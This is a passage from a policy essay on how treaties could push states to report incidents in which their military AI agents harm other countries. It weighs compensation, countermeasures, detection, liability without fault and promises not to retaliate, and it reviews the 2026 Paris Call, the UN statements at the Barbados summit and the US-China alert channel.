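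A treaty could build on this by requiring a state that stayed silent to pay more compensation. Suppose a prompt warning would hold B's losses to $200 million, while silence would let them reach $500 million. Suppose exposure would also cost A the equivalent of $100 million in embarrassment and lost secrets, whether A reported the incident or was caught. Reporting would cost A $300 million. Silence would cost it $600 million if B could prove A was responsible and nothing otherwise, so A should report if it thinks B has at least a 50% chance of proving it. If the treaty doubled the compensation for the $300 million of damage that a warning would have prevented, being caught after staying silent would cost A $900 million, and the threshold would fall to 33%.

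These invented figures assume that A pays what it owes, and a powerful state may not. Albania didn't settle the compensation it owed in the Corfu Channel case until the 1990s. The United States never paid Nicaragua under the 1986 judgment. It vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after a change of government. If A can ignore every order to pay, reporting costs it $100 million in exposure and silence costs it at most the same. A then has no reason to report, however large the treaty's extra compensation is on paper.

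Countermeasures are a poor substitute for penalties. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001, an injured state may use them only to make the other state meet its obligations, not to punish it, and they must be proportionate and not involve force. Once A has stopped the agent and paid for the damage, B has to lift them, even if A stayed silent for a week. A small country that suspended a trade agreement with a large one would also probably hurt itself more than the large one.

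Withdrawing treaty benefits looks more promising, because other members can do it without A's cooperation or a court order. Suppose A ignores all orders to pay. If silence also cost it $150 million in lost benefits, it should report when the chance of detection is at least 40%. Cutting A off from other members' warnings would be a mistake, since its next accident could then spread further. Members could instead suspend its access to shared test results, or its companies' access to their markets. French President Emmanuel Macron has suggested something close to the second option. According to allAfrica (2026), he argued that companies and countries should have to agree to the principles of his own AI declaration to get access to markets.

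Even this would be difficult to use against the United States or China. Their companies supply most of the advanced models, so a country that excluded them would harm itself too. A group as large as the European Union might still exclude them in an extreme case. The decision would be easier if the treaty made the suspension automatic after a finding by independent experts, so that no government had to act first.

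### Raising the chance of detection

Since penalties are weak, a state's incentive to report depends largely on how likely others are to discover an incident it conceals. Instruments can detect particles from nuclear accidents a thousand miles away, and scientists can trace emissions of a banned gas to a province. AI incidents leave evidence mainly in computer logs, which the responsible state may control.

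B's own logs are the best starting point. If members agreed to keep such logs for a fixed period and to let a shared technical team examine them after an attack, a small country could draw on forensic skills it lacks. The team could also compare traces from several victims. The International Court's ruling in the Corfu case could also help B. The Court said that a victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when the evidence lies in another state's territory.

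Insiders are another possible source, though a soldier who discloses a military accident usually risks prison. Routine inspections of military AI would reveal more, but governments that guard these systems closely are unlikely to let foreigners examine them. Outsiders may have almost no chance of discovering incidents that stay inside A's own data center, and no realistic penalty for silence would make up for that.

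### What injured states would have to give up

B's government may reasonably ask why it should give up its best evidence to the state that stopped its ports. Small countries already feel exposed. According to allAfrica, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados was asked at a UN summit there in November 2026 whether an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She said yes, and she also wanted her government to be able to cut off the company's models in an emergency.

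The best reply is to leave compensation intact and remove the need to prove fault. The treaty under which Canada made its satellite claim already works like this. A state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, however careful the state has been. If A had to pay for harm done by its military AI on the same basis, B would need to show only whose agent it was and what the damage cost. An AI treaty could let B use A's warning to prove whose agent it was, but not for any other purpose, such as prosecuting A's operators or claiming that A had been reckless. B would then give up very little and gain a warning it might otherwise never have received.

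This arrangement makes reporting more expensive for A, because its call commits it to pay. Capping payments for states that report promptly would reduce that cost but leave B's citizens with less compensation. Governments that operate a lot of military AI might refuse to sign. Similarly, fewer states have joined the space liability treaty than the main treaty on outer space.

No clause can remove the embarrassment or hide what the warning reveals about A's capabilities. If A explains how its agent got into the ports, B learns of a weakness that A may have been saving for a war. A can limit the exposure by telling B only that the agent is A's, what it is doing and how to stop it. B doesn't need to know who built it or what else it can do. Even that much confirms that A has such an agent, and some governments will decide that the secret matters more than B's ports, regardless of any rule about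 evidence.

A dishonest government could also abuse the protection. A might deliberately attack B's ports, wait until the damage was done, and then report an accident. The treaty should therefore withhold protection from deliberate acts, as the specimen clause for companies does. But a neutral panel could take a year to decide whether an act was deliberate, and B's military would have to decide that morning. A rule that only keeps the warning out of court would still be of little use to an attacker, because B could act on everything else it knew. The danger is greater if B has also promised not to retaliate.

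Yet an honest government may want a limit on retaliation most of all. A's strongest reason to call B on Tuesday morning is to stop B from treating the intrusion as an act of war. B could promise in advance to take no countermeasures over an accident that A reports within a few hours, as long as A helps to stop it and B has no independent evidence of intent. For states, this promise is the closest equivalent to the reduced penalty a polluter gets for reporting its own release. B would also benefit, because it doesn't want to start a conflict by mistake.

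### What governments agreed in 2026

The Paris Call of November 9, published by Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers reporting most extensively. Its signatories recognize the value of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", including between governments, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Policymakers promise confidential channels where whistleblowers can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

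The declaration neither protects states that report their own incidents nor penalizes those that don't. It calls for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". That aim is sensible, but pursuing it without protecting reports would give states and companies another reason not to report incidents.

The Dutch government's copy of the Paris Call lists leaders from nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and Macron later counted 18 heads of state and government. But neither the United States nor China had signed when Stanciuc (2026) reported on it in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said it lacked teeth.

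At the close of the Barbados summit on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a broader framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Common verification methods could make it riskier for states to stay silent about incidents. The published outlines don't mention any protection for those who report, and others will have to negotiate the details because Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

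The United States and China have an agreement that comes closer to the port example. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and kept the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the American one says "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one says "AI".

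Neither side has published much more than that. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

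The vagueness may have made the channel easier to agree on, and it leaves room to add terms later. Bessent has described part of the channel's purpose as preventing a misunderstanding between the two systems, which is why A would call B. The two governments could exchange short letters promising that neither will treat an alert as an admission or submit it to a court, and that neither will retaliate over a reported accident while the other is helping to stop it. They would give up almost nothing by making the promise about courts, since neither is likely to sue the other. The promise about retaliation would be harder to make, and each would have to trust the other to keep it even after an accident had shut down the other's ports.
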